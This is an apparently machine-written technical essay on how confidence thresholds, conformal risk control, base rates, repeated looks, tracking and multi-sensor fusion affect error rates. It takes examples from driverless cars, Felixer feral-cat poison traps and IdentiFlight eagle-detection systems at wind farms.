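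A tester needs at least 299 independent detections, all correct, to claim with 95% confidence that a machine acting at a 0.99 threshold is wrong less than 1% of the time. If its true error rate were 1%, it would still get through that many without an error about 5% of the time. Consecutive video frames don't count as independent, since they show the same objects from nearly the same place.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tried to check whether fewer than 1% of accepted lidar car detections were wrong. By their formula, this check needs at least 368 independent recordings in each condition, all without a wrong detection. One of the two standard datasets they used left only 9 to 12 daytime rain recordings for the check. When they counted each recording as one unit, they could neither confirm nor refute the 1% limit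 in any condition.

### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Some designers would rather set a maximum miss rate than assign a numerical penalty to each miss. Lowering the threshold until the detector misses, say, 20% of the objects in a set of labelled images does not guarantee that it will stay within that rate on new images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the miss rate measured on a limited set of images fluctuates, and a search for the highest acceptable threshold tends to pick one whose measured miss rate was low by chance.

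Conformal risk control adds a margin for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, state it for many kinds of error. For a detector, take n labelled calibration images, and let R(τ) be the share of objects that the detector misses at threshold τ, calculated for each image and then averaged over the images. The method picks the highest τ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

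where α is the permitted average miss rate. The left-hand side is the average miss rate over n + 1 images, the extra one being an imaginary image in which the detector misses everything. With 99 calibration images and α at 20%, the measured rate has to be 19.2% or lower. With 9 images it has to be 11.1% or lower. With fewer than 4, no threshold qualifies.

The proof assumes that each of the n + 1 images, the n calibration images and the new one the detector will meet, is equally likely to be the new one. If someone used all n + 1 images to choose a threshold that kept their average miss rate at or below α, the expected miss rate on the new image would also be at most α. The actual method works without the new image and assigns it the highest possible miss rate, so it never sets a higher threshold than that. Lowering the threshold never adds misses, so the limit still holds.

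In practice the margin between the miss rate and α is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues set α to 10% for a program that lists the kinds of object in a photograph. They calibrated it on 4,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating this for 1,000 random splits of the images. On average, the program missed 9.96% of the kinds present.

The guarantee covers an average over images, so the detector may miss far more than 20% of the objects in crowded or distant scenes if it misses few in easy ones. The method doesn't limit false alarms, and neither does *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), which adapts it to detectors by setting the confidence threshold first and then the box sizes and the lists of possible classes. No threshold can recover objects for which the detector produces no box at any score.

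Changes in weather can break this symmetry, which statisticians call exchangeability. It fails when the calibration images come from a mixture of conditions but the next thousand images all show fog, because fog lasts for hours. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a weaker limit for this case. The expected miss rate is at most α plus the sum, over all calibration images, of the total variation distance between the conditions in which that image was taken and the present ones. This distance runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions that never produce the same image. With 128 calibration images and a distance of only 0.01 for each, the sum is 1.28, so the limit is above 100% and doesn't rule out any miss rate.

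*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives more weight to calibration images that are expected to resemble the new ones. Taylor and colleagues object that nobody knows in practice how much the calibration images differ from the new ones, so the choice of weights is guesswork. They instead calibrated a separate threshold for each kind of weather.

### A clear-day threshold at night

Taylor and colleagues used YOLOv8x, a large YOLO model trained on everyday photographs, and varied only the threshold. They allowed an average miss rate of 20% and tested on two collections of real images. They used 889 of DAWN's traffic photographs, which show fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, and daytime and nighttime driving images from BDD100K.

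| Test images | How the threshold was set | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One threshold for all DAWN weather | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Separately for each kind | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | On clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | Separately for each night condition | within 20% | 43–117 |

The single DAWN threshold exceeded the 20% limit in fog in 98% of 200 random divisions of the images, so the result did not depend on one particular division. Separate thresholds met the guarantee of conformal risk control in every condition, but at night they let through many false boxes. Counts by Mahin and colleagues give about 13 vehicles and people per clear-day BDD100K training image. If night images contain as many, finding 80% of them would mean accepting about 11 correct boxes and 43 to 117 false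 ones. Only 8 to 20% of the boxes would then be correct, and a car could not brake for all of them.

Using separate thresholds for different weather also requires the machine to identify the current weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their attempts did not reliably detect fog.

Even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, the detector produced no matching box for between 11 and 18% of the objects, so a permitted miss rate of 10% would have been impossible to meet at any threshold.

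Taylor and colleagues propose having the user set λ instead. A second, much smaller model estimates the probability that each box is real, and the system keeps the box if that probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). The model uses the box's confidence score, size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes, and numbers from inside the detector. The extra inputs allow it to rank a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one, which ordinary recalibration cannot do. Taylor and colleagues fitted the model to 21,831 BDD100K images.

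On other BDD100K images, the probabilities had a calibration error of 0.11 percentage points. This low figure is somewhat suspect, because the training images yielded about 150 boxes each, and most of them must have been easy to dismiss. In DAWN's fog, the same model gave probabilities that were too low. With λ at 10, the cut-off is 9.1%, and the system would discard some boxes in fog that it should keep under the cost rule.

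For a fixed λ, setting a different threshold for each kind of weather gained almost nothing. The combined penalty for misses and false alarms was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of one threshold for all weather. Separate thresholds made a large difference in the table because there the miss rate was fixed, so the designer had to lower the threshold at night until the detector found enough objects, however many false alarms that caused. With a fixed λ, the designer stops lowering the threshold when finding the next real object would add too many false alarms, so the detector misses more objects at night.

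Taylor and colleagues had yet to report how much the new rule reduces the overall cost compared with a single threshold, on BDD100K and on DAWN. They had finished a narrower comparison, between the model and a version without the numbers from inside the detector. Including those numbers reduced the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K and made little difference on DAWN. They had also planned, but not yet tested, two further steps. One was to refit the probabilities for each condition, which might correct the error in fog. The other was to apply conformal risk control to λ itself, so that the system would use the designer's λ, or a higher one if the miss limit required it. The guarantee would again hold only for images that resemble the calibration images from the same condition.

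### When a new threshold helps

Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither change restores lost information. The image and the detector determine how well the scores separate real targets from false ones, and therefore how much reducing one kind of error increases the other.

Patel and Jung's lidar tests distinguish several reasons why a threshold can fail in new conditions. When they moved a threshold from one collection, with its own detector, to the other, it let through about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%, even though the scores separated right detections from wrong ones better than before. The scores had only shifted along the scale, and a new threshold can fully correct that kind of error.

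In one collection, wrong detections made up 34% of all detections at close range and 76% far away, where the scores were also worse at separating right detections from wrong ones. In rain, the scores separated them about as well as in clear weather, but wrong detections were more common. As a result, a threshold chosen in clear weather to keep wrong detections below 10% let them reach an estimated 17% in rain. A stricter threshold could reduce that percentage, but it would also reject more real cars.

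Even when Patel and Jung tested thresholds in the same conditions they were chosen for, keeping wrong detections below 1% meant rejecting about two-thirds or more of the correct ones. A cat trap might still work with that many missed detections, but a car could not, and needs more light, a closer view or another sensor instead.

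## Rare targets, repeated looks and second sensors

If targets are rarer in a new place, a detector can be wrong far more often when it acts there, even if its recall and false alarm rate stay the same. The base rate is the share of looks that contain a target, where a look might be one image or one animal walking past a trap.

Suppose a target is present in 1 of 10,000 looks, and the detector has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%, meaning it raises a false alarm on 1% of the looks without a target. In a million looks, it would report 95 of the 100 targets and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be real, so a machine that acted on every alarm would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

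Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates:

P(target | alarm) = rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π))

Here r is the recall, π the base rate and q the false alarm rate. Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 0.99%. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real, and to about 1 in a million for 99% of them to be real, as the owner of the cat trap wanted.

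*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on cameras that inspect structures for damage, describes the usual mistake of expecting an alarm from a seemingly accurate system to be right while ignoring how rare the damage is.

Calibrated confidence scores become too high when targets are rarer than they were in the test images. Suppose half the animals in a set of test photographs are cats, and a score of 0.9 correctly means odds of 9 to 1 that the animal is a cat. At a trap where only 1 passing animal in 100 is a cat, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. This assumes that cats look the same in both places, and that other animals do too.

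### Errors per hour

A camera sensor typically delivers 20 to 30 frames a second, according to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). At 25 frames a second, a detector processes 90,000 images an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% per image produces 900 false alarms an hour. A rate of about one per thousand images, the limit SMIRK's developers chose, would still produce 90 an hour. SMIRK would raise far fewer in practice because it analyses images only after a radar detection.

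Security engineers have the same difficulty with software that scans network traffic for attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the software's false alarm rates fell only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data grew by much more.

Those 900 false alarms could all come from one bush that stays in view for 36 seconds, or from hundreds of unrelated flickers of noise. The difference affects how well the usual remedy, waiting for more frames, works.

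### Three detections in five frames

Many machines confirm a detection automatically before acting on it. For example, a car might brake only if the detector reports a pedestrian in at least 3 of 5 consecutive frames. If the frames are independent and the detector reports a pedestrian in each with probability p, the chance of at least k reports in n frames is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

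where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of n. With a real pedestrian and a recall of 0.7 per frame, the terms for three, four and five detections are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to about 0.84. On an empty road with false alarms at 0.05 per frame, the sum is about 0.0012. The rule seems to improve both numbers at once, cutting false alarms more than fortyfold.

Requiring detections in three of five frames raises recall here only because the single-frame rate of 0.7 is above one half. Since three of five is a majority, the same rule lowers rates that are below one half. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the small YOLO model found 25% of people at night. Under this rule, it would find only about 10% of them in any given five frames.

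The false alarm figure also covers only one set of five frames, but a running camera completes a new set 25 times a second. A new false alarm begins when there are false detections in the latest frame and in exactly two of the previous four, but not in the frame before those five. The probability of this at each frame is 6p³(1 − p)³, or 0.00064, which gives about 58 false alarms an hour. That is far fewer than the 4,500 an hour from single frames, but it is still nearly one a minute.

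### When the errors repeat

Independence between frames is a poor assumption here, because a bush that resembles a person in one frame almost certainly still does 40 milliseconds later. If every false alarm and every miss lasts for all five frames, the rule leaves the false alarm rate at 0.05 and recall at 0.7, the same as with a single frame.

A small share of persistent errors can remove most of the gain from repeated looks. Suppose 1 scene in 100 contains a bush that the detector mistakes for a target in every frame, and in all other scenes false alarms occur at random in 4% of frames. The false-alarm rate per frame is still about 5%, but the 3-of-5 rule produces false alarms in 1.06% of scenes, about nine times the rate the formula gives.

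Misses also persist across frames. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) describes a surveillance video in which a group of people walks into a dark part of the scene. As the light dims, the software undercounts them in more and more frames. This is only one scene, but misses should persist wherever their cause lasts longer than a few frames, as darkness and fog do.

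Waiting helps more if the view changes in the meantime. At 25 frames a second, five frames span 160 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 16 metres per second covers only 2.6 metres, so the five images are nearly identical. Gottschalk and colleagues guess that errors are still strongly correlated after less than a metre of driving and mostly unrelated after 10 metres. Five views spaced 10 metres apart would take 40 metres of driving, or 2.5 seconds.

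If SMIRK needed all five such views of a standing pedestrian first detected at 64 metres, only 24 metres would remain for braking. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 16 metres to stop from that speed. At 5 metres per second squared, more typical of a wet road, it needs 26 metres and would hit the pedestrian. A trap has more time, but its camera doesn't move, so a motionless bush looks the same after a minute.

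A published mean delay can make a system look faster than it is if the average leaves out targets the system never confirmed. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026), a paper on tracking with pings, calculates the mean time to confirmation only from runs in which the system confirmed the target. The paper reports the chance of confirmation separately, and the mean delay is of little use without that figure.

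### Tracking

The 3-of-5 rule alone can't distinguish three detections of one pedestrian from single detections of three different bushes. A tracker solves this by linking detections of the same object across frames. For each object it keeps a track, a record of position, size, speed and usually class. In each new frame, the tracker predicts where each object should be, matches the new detections to those predictions, and corrects the tracks. A detection that matches nothing starts a tentative track, and the tracker deletes tracks that go unmatched for too long.

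How long is too long depends on whether misses persist. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a car that a lidar detector lost for three frames, probably because it was distant and black. Suppose the tracker was 99.9% certain that the car existed, and the detector misses a car that is there 5% of the time. If misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of only 1 in 8,000, and the probability that the car exists falls to

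(0.05³ × 0.999) / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

The tracker would probably discard a real car. Motro and Ghosh add a yes-or-no property, "detectable", to each track. This property tends to keep its value from one frame to the next, so three misses in a row are unsurprising and the probability stays at 0.875. They report that modelling persistent errors improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

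Trackers also lose objects that the detector finds. *Local Metrics for Multi-Object Tracking* (2021) compares 11 trackers and finds that they split one object into several tracks far more often than they merge different objects into one. After a split, the tracker restarts its count of confirming detections from zero and loses its speed estimate.

A changing class label can cause such a split. Suppose the detector labels someone pushing a bicycle "person", "bicycle", "person", "bicycle" and "other" in five successive frames. It has detected something in the right place every time, but no label appears three times. If the tracker matches detections only within a class, no track is long enough to give a reliable speed either, which is roughly what happened in the Uber crash. A safer design matches detections by position and size and stores a probability for each class in the track. It can then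 confirm that something is crossing the road before it determines what that thing is. However, this design may occasionally join a pedestrian's track to that of a parked car behind them.

### Two sensors: both, or either

More frames from the same camera often repeat the same error, but a sensor that measures something else may not. The simplest ways to combine two sensors are to act only when both report a target or to act when either does. The table uses invented rates for an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, and assumes their errors are independent.

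| | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 70% | 5% |
| Thermal camera alone | 80% | 4% |
| Both must agree | 56% | 0.2% |
| Either is enough | 94% | 8.8% |
| Both must agree, ordinary camera blinded | 0% | 0% |
| Either is enough, ordinary camera blinded | 80% | 4% |

Requiring both sensors to agree suits a poison trap, where a false alarm does more harm than a miss. If fog blinds one sensor, the trap stops working. In the same fog, a car that required agreement would stop braking for pedestrians, so there is more reason to let either sensor trigger the brakes, even if that causes extra stops. Under that rule, though, a faulty sensor that constantly reports a target will constantly trigger the machine.

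SMIRK requires both sensors, since a pedestrian that its radar misses never reaches the camera's detector. Many newer systems use neither rule and feed both sensors into one network, which learns how to weigh them, but this doesn't ensure that one sensor can make up for the other's failure. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the networks it tested still depended strongly on the camera, so deliberate interference with the camera image badly degraded the combined result. Interfering with the radar generally did less harm.

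In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a network that combines camera and lidar continued to detect objects reliably when the camera was blocked and the lidar was clean, but its range shrank when the lidar was blocked. These conclusions come from comparing pictures of the detections, so they show which sensor the network needed more but don't measure how many pedestrians it would miss in fog.

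### How often camera and lidar miss the same object

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often it fails at the same time as the first. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same driving scenes and checked which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss an object if their misses were independent.

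| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Accepting a detection from either sensor finds 68.8% of the objects, compared with 60.2% for lidar alone and 46.4% for the camera alone. If the two sensors' misses were independent, together they would have found 78.7%. The shortfall appears at every distance, presumably because an object that is small or half hidden is hard for both to detect.

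The absolute numbers look worse than performance on the road would be, because a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one enough when seen from above. If a camera finds a pedestrian but misjudges the distance, that can count as a miss. The study leaves out false alarms and doesn't separate night or bad weather from clear days. The lidar's advantage over the camera should grow in darkness, but both sensors would perform worse in fog.

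A second network processing the same image is probably a weaker safeguard than a second sensor. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs, then measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. Changing the design of one network made hardly any difference. The correlation between the camera's and the lidar's misses in the last row of the table is about 0.4, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

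Even a slight correlation between two detectors' errors matters when errors are rare. If each detector fails with a small probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail together with a probability of about ρp + p². With p at 1 in 1,000, independent detectors both fail once in a million cases. A correlation of only 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as frequent. Testers can't easily rule out such a correlation, because doing so takes about as many test images as testing the combined system directly.

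### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Companies disagree about whether driverless cars need sensors other than cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and doesn't use lidar in its production cars. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "fool's errand". Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses cameras, lidar and radar together.

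People drive with two eyes and no lidar, so a camera can in principle supply enough information to drive about as well as a person. In a talk reported in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, grants that cameras alone are "a very reasonable way to go" for roughly human performance or for assisting a driver. Cameras are also cheap, and every car needs them anyway to read signs and traffic lights.

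Musk has gone further and argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe because their data conflict, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. Sensors do conflict often. In the data of Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar differed on 31% of all objects, with one finding the object and the other missing it. That is 45% of the objects that at least one of them found. Software has to resolve each conflict, and if it acts on every radar echo from a bridge or drain cover, the car will brake needlessly. But in most of the conflicts between camera and lidar, the lidar found an object that the camera missed. Removing the lidar would end those conflicts, but the system would then miss the objects.

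Dolgov's main argument for more sensors is that a camera-only system's safety stops improving "way too early" for a car without a driver. He gives the example of a Waymo car that drove itself back to the depot after its wipers caught a branch that covered a camera. Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now product chief at General Motors, makes a similar case, citing radar's direct measurement of speed and its ability to work in fog and glare. Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* reports his comments in Romanian, from an interview with The Verge. Both men work for companies that have chosen to use several types of sensor.

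*Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had extended its robotaxi service in Austin by an hour, to 11 p.m. In October 2026 Musk said the main remaining problem for the camera-based cars at night was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". The headline slightly overstates the restriction, since the sun sets in Austin soon after seven at that time of year and the cars already drive for hours in the dark.

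Lambert concludes that lidar is the answer because it works the same at midnight as at noon, but it may miss a kitten. A lidar with 32 beams spread over 40 degrees leaves gaps of about 70 centimetres between beams at 30 metres, so a kitten could lie between two of them. Cao and colleagues recommend relying on the camera when the lidar receives fewer than five points from a cone or pedestrian. DonanımHaber also mentions a report of a cat that ended up under a Waymo car despite the car's sensors.

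Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) claims that its data make the need for several sensors "clear", but gives no comparison with cameras alone. Comparing Waymo's crash rates with Tesla's can't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two services also differ in software and experience. A better test would replay Waymo's recorded night drives without the lidar and radar data and count the people and animals the software then misses. Until someone publishes such a result, the physics supports using several sensors on a driverless car at night or in fog, mainly because lidar and radar still work when it is too dark for a camera.

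## Devices that act on animals without a human check

Some of the best public records of machines acting without human confirmation come from conservation work. In Australia, a trap called the Felixer sprays poison on feral cats. At some wind farms, a camera system called IdentiFlight signals turbines to stop when an eagle comes near. Both keep photographs of the animals they act on and of those they leave alone, so biologists could count how often each system acted on the wrong animal or missed a target.

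### How a Felixer selects a cat

A Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track or fence. When a cat walks past within about 4 metres, the box squirts a gel containing the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate) onto the cat's side. The cat swallows the poison when it licks its fur.

In models up to 3.1, the decision to fire doesn't involve an image at all. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe the rule. Four lidar beams cross the animal's path in a diamond pattern, and the trap fires only if:

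- the animal breaks both side beams at the same time and at about the same distance
- nothing breaks the top beam
- nothing blocks the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would
- the animal moves between the beams at a speed typical of a cat or fox.

An upright kangaroo breaks the top beam, and the belly of a short-legged animal blocks the bottom one. The device does not use colour, fur or face. A camera photographs each event, but only to keep a record.

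Model 3.2 adds a neural network that classifies the camera image. According to the Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group, this network supplements the lidar sensors. Most published results come from the lidar models, so they don't measure how well the camera classifier works.

### Thirty months in the desert

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of up to nine Felixers in Sturt National Park, in the New South Wales desert, from March 2021 to August 2023.

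| What passed the trap | Events | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cats | 1,144 | 292 |
| Foxes (also targets) | 4 | 1 |
| Kangaroos | 1,378 | 9 |
| Bilbies (rabbit-sized marsupials) | 164 | 1 |
| Vehicles | 2,389 | 0 |
| People | 273 | 0 |
| Debris, moving plants, no visible animal | 3,527 | 1 |
| Other animals and unclear images | 8,546 | 0 |
| Total | 17,425 | 304 |

The traps fired at 292 of 1,144 passing cats, a recall of about 26%. Cats accounted for 292 of the 304 firings, a precision of about 96%. The traps fired at 11 of the 16,277 non-targets, a specificity of 99.93%. These figures depend on counting every cat as a correct target, which is reasonable in a remote desert park but wouldn't be near a town with pets.

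The specificity looks so high partly because most of the non-targets, such as mice, vehicles and blowing debris, were easy to distinguish from a cat with four lidar beams. The traps fired on 0.65% of kangaroo passes, about ten times the average for non-targets. All nine kangaroos they fired on were moving slowly on all fours.

Cats made up about one event in 15. If they had made up only one in 1,000, the precision would have been about 27%, by Bayes' rule. Cats were rarer in a fenced reserve where, on two occasions, staff moved in up to five Felixers to kill a single cat that had got in. Only 7 of 1,901 events there were cat passes, and the traps fired twice, once at a cat and once at a bilby, one of the threatened species the reserve protects. Two firings are too few to calculate a rate, but they are consistent with lower precision when cats are rare.

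### Conservative and standard settings

The lidar models have a standard setting and a conservative one, in which they fire less readily. The state parks service allowed only the conservative setting for the first 24 months.

| Model and setting | Cat passes | Cats fired at |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, lidar, conservative | 728 | 20.2% |
| 3.1, lidar, conservative | 155 | 22.6% |
| 3.0, lidar, standard | 155 (probably 70) | 40.0% |
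| 3.1, lidar, standard | 68 | 42.6% |
| 3.2, camera classifier | 123 | 43.9% |

The number 155 appears twice in the paper, and the second is probably a mistake. The passes add up to 1,144 if the second 155 is replaced with 70.

The standard setting roughly doubled recall, but the share of kangaroo passes that ended in a firing rose from 0.41% (4 of 979) to 2.25% (5 of 222). Where cats and kangaroos pass equally often, switching to the standard setting would produce about 11 extra firings at cats for each extra firing at a kangaroo. Under the cost rule, the switch is worth making if spraying a kangaroo is less than 11 times as bad as missing a cat.

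In this desert it probably is. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges to have an even chance of dying. But figures cited by Rickards and colleagues suggest that an eastern grey kangaroo of the same weight would need less than one. The best setting therefore depends on which species live nearby and how many of them pass.

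The camera model fired at about as many cats as the standard lidar setting and at nothing else. This is encouraging, but the camera model ran for only 601 trap nights (one trap running for one night), compared with 4,723 for the lidar models, which averaged one wrong firing every 429 trap nights. If the camera model were no better, it would still have had about a one-in-four chance of no wrong firings in 601 trap nights.

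### Cats that got away

If passes were independent, a trap with a recall of 26% would fire at about 87% of cats within seven passes. But misses can repeat from pass to pass, as they do from frame to frame. One cat in the fenced reserve passed Felixers six times without being fired at, and a trap killed it on the seventh pass, 30 days after staff first detected it. Pedler and colleagues suspect that the cat was too small for the height of the sensors.

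An earlier trial found much higher recall. Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, set 20 lidar Felixers in a fenced desert paddock for six weeks. The traps fired at cats on 33 of 43 passes (77%) and at none of 1,024 non-targets. Pedler and colleagues attribute the lower recall in their trial to later software that made the rule stricter. John Read, an author of all three Felixer studies, founded the company that makes the trap, and Katherine Moseby, an author of two, is a shareholder. Neither helped collect or analyse the Felixer data in the desert trial.

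Felixers didn't always kill the cats they correctly fired at. Of nine cats with satellite collars that were fired at, three survived, one because a software fault delayed the spray by 60 milliseconds and the gel missed. In 18 other cases, staff had loaded too few cartridges, so the trap made a loud noise but sprayed nothing. After this happened to one collared male, he lived near other Felixers for at least nine months, and none of them photographed him. A failed firing can thus teach an animal to avoid the machine.

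Cameras detected cats 19 times per 100 camera nights in the area with Felixer traps and 46 times per 100 in the open park next to it. The comparison involves only one area of each kind, and cats could move between them, so the traps may not explain the whole difference.

### Tasmanian devils

Rickards and colleagues tested lidar Felixers in Tasmania in a non-lethal mode that only took photographs. They worried most about quolls, spotted marsupial predators about the size of a cat. The traps classed 1 of 507 spotted-tailed quoll passes and none of 154 eastern quoll passes as targets. Quolls have short legs, so their bodies block the bottom beam, and they tend to bound rather than walk like cats.

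Tasmanian devils, which are endangered, fared far worse. The traps classed 23.1% of 528 devil passes as targets, compared with 48.1% of cat passes. Devils resemble cats in size, shape and gait, the only things the lidar beams measure. A camera would also show a devil's black coat and broad head.

At the measured rates, the traps would fire on about 48 of every 100 cat passes and 231 of every 1,000 devil passes. Where ten devils pass for every cat, only about 17% of these firings would be at cats. If both species passed equally often, the share would be 68%.

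These rates come almost entirely from the aggressive setting, which fires most readily. Too few animals passed the traps on the conservative setting to show whether it would avoid firing at devils. A single firing would be unlikely to kill most devils. It would take more than one 8-milligram cartridge to give a 2.5-kilogram devil, about the smallest that lives independently, a 50% chance of dying. However, smaller doses can still make devils sick, and several traps could spray the same animal.

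Rickards and colleagues asked for tests of the camera model on devils. The regional Cradle Coast Authority set out to train the classifier on devils at Woolnorth and on Maria Island between 2024 and 2026, in a project called *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat*. According to the Authority's project description, Felixers cannot currently be used on mainland Tasmania. No one appears to have published a figure yet for how often the camera model mistakes a devil for a cat.

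With ten devils per cat and the same recall, the trap could fire on no more than about 1 in 2,060 devil passes if 99% of its firings were to hit cats. Showing with 95% confidence that it met this limit would take about 6,200 devil passes without a firing, nearly 12 times as many as Rickards and colleagues recorded.

### Testing the trap at each new site

Animals other than devils also fit the lidar rule. Reardon-Smith (2025) reports in *The bush turkey among the cats*, an essay based on fieldwork with rangers, that Felixers outside the desert fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. These errors, for which she gives no counts, led the manufacturer to add the camera.

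People still check the camera's identifications at each new site before arming the trap, though nobody confirms individual firings after that. Reardon-Smith found that users generally run the trap in camera-only mode for several months, until it stops misidentifying other animals. In a Queensland rainforest, a ranger also levelled the ground with a shovel and put the trap on artificial grass to keep mud off the camera and sensors.

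A photo-only trial finds common errors but can miss rare ones. On Bruny Island, off Tasmania, five Felixers ran in photo-only mode for four to five months in 2021 and photographed 1,141 native animals without mistaking any for a cat, according to NRM South (2023), a regional conservation body. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.26% per native animal. Cats passed only 11 times, so at that rate, and with the recall measured elsewhere in Tasmania, about a third of the firings would be at native animals.

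South West NRM's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* describes a longer trial of the camera model in the forests of south-western Australia. The trial ran several traps for just over 12 months across 2025 and 2026, so it should reveal far more about rare errors than the 601 trap nights in the desert.

### Stopping wind turbines for eagles

Each IdentiFlight unit has eight fixed wide-angle cameras that detect moving objects in every direction. A movable high-resolution stereo camera then turns towards each object, measures its distance and photographs it five times a second. Software classifies the object as an eagle or something else, and can stop a turbine if an eagle is close or on course to hit the blades.

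The main difficulty is distance. In an early test, the system classified birds as eagles at a median distance of 793 metres. At that distance, a two-metre wingspan would cover fewer than five pixels in a car camera with 32 pixels per degree.

In *Automated monitoring for birds in flight*, McClure, Martinson and Allison (2018) compared four IdentiFlight units with four experienced observers watching the same sky at a wind farm in Wyoming. Raptor biologists then identified 1,162 of the birds from photographs.

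| | IdentiFlight | Human observers |
|---|---|---|
| Eagles missed, of 149 | 9 (6%) | 47 (32%) |
| Other birds called eagles, of 1,013 | 287 (28%) | 21 (2%) |
| Share of "eagle" reports that were right | 33% | 83% |

The manufacturer set the system's detection threshold to avoid misses, even though this causes more false alarms, because a needless stop loses a few minutes of electricity, while a miss can kill a protected bird and expose the operator to prosecution. The threshold therefore explains some of the difference between the machine and the observers.

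The 28% may not apply to all birds, because IdentiFlight also detected 5,958 that the observers didn't see, mostly farther away, and nobody checked the photographs of those. The companies behind the system helped fund the study, and the manufacturer matched the two sets of sightings. The results don't extend to darkness or fog, because the observers counted birds only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and only when visibility exceeded 800 metres.

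### Ravens in California

A longer study gave less favourable results. *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) followed IdentiFlight for a year at a Californian wind farm whose owner funded the research. The system logged its stop orders but did not control the turbines. It correctly classified 77% of eagle images and 85% of other images. The images were taken about once a second, so one bird could appear in many of them, and the percentages aren't directly comparable with the Wyoming figures, which count individual birds.

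Of the 6,289 stop orders that biologists could check, 850 (13.5%) were for eagles, and the rest were mostly for ravens. The system issued an order only when its confidence that the target was an eagle exceeded 89%. One bird could trigger several orders, so this isn't a clean test of calibration, but the gap between 89% and 13.5% is too large to treat the confidence score as a probability.

The software changed several times during the year, and for four months a failed seal left an oily film on the camera windows.

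| Period | Eagle images missed | Other images called eagles | Eagles' share of images | Stop orders for eagles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 9% | 15% | 6.5% | 129 of 460 (28%) |
| Neural network added | 31% | 4% | 7.2% | 58 of 229 (25%) |
| Oily windows | 35% | 9% | 9.4% | 368 of 1,824 (20%) |
| Windows replaced, network partly overridden | 16% | 23% | 9.9% | 228 of 1,572 (15%) |
| Network retrained, override removed | 10% | 16% | 2.1% | 67 of 2,204 (3%) |

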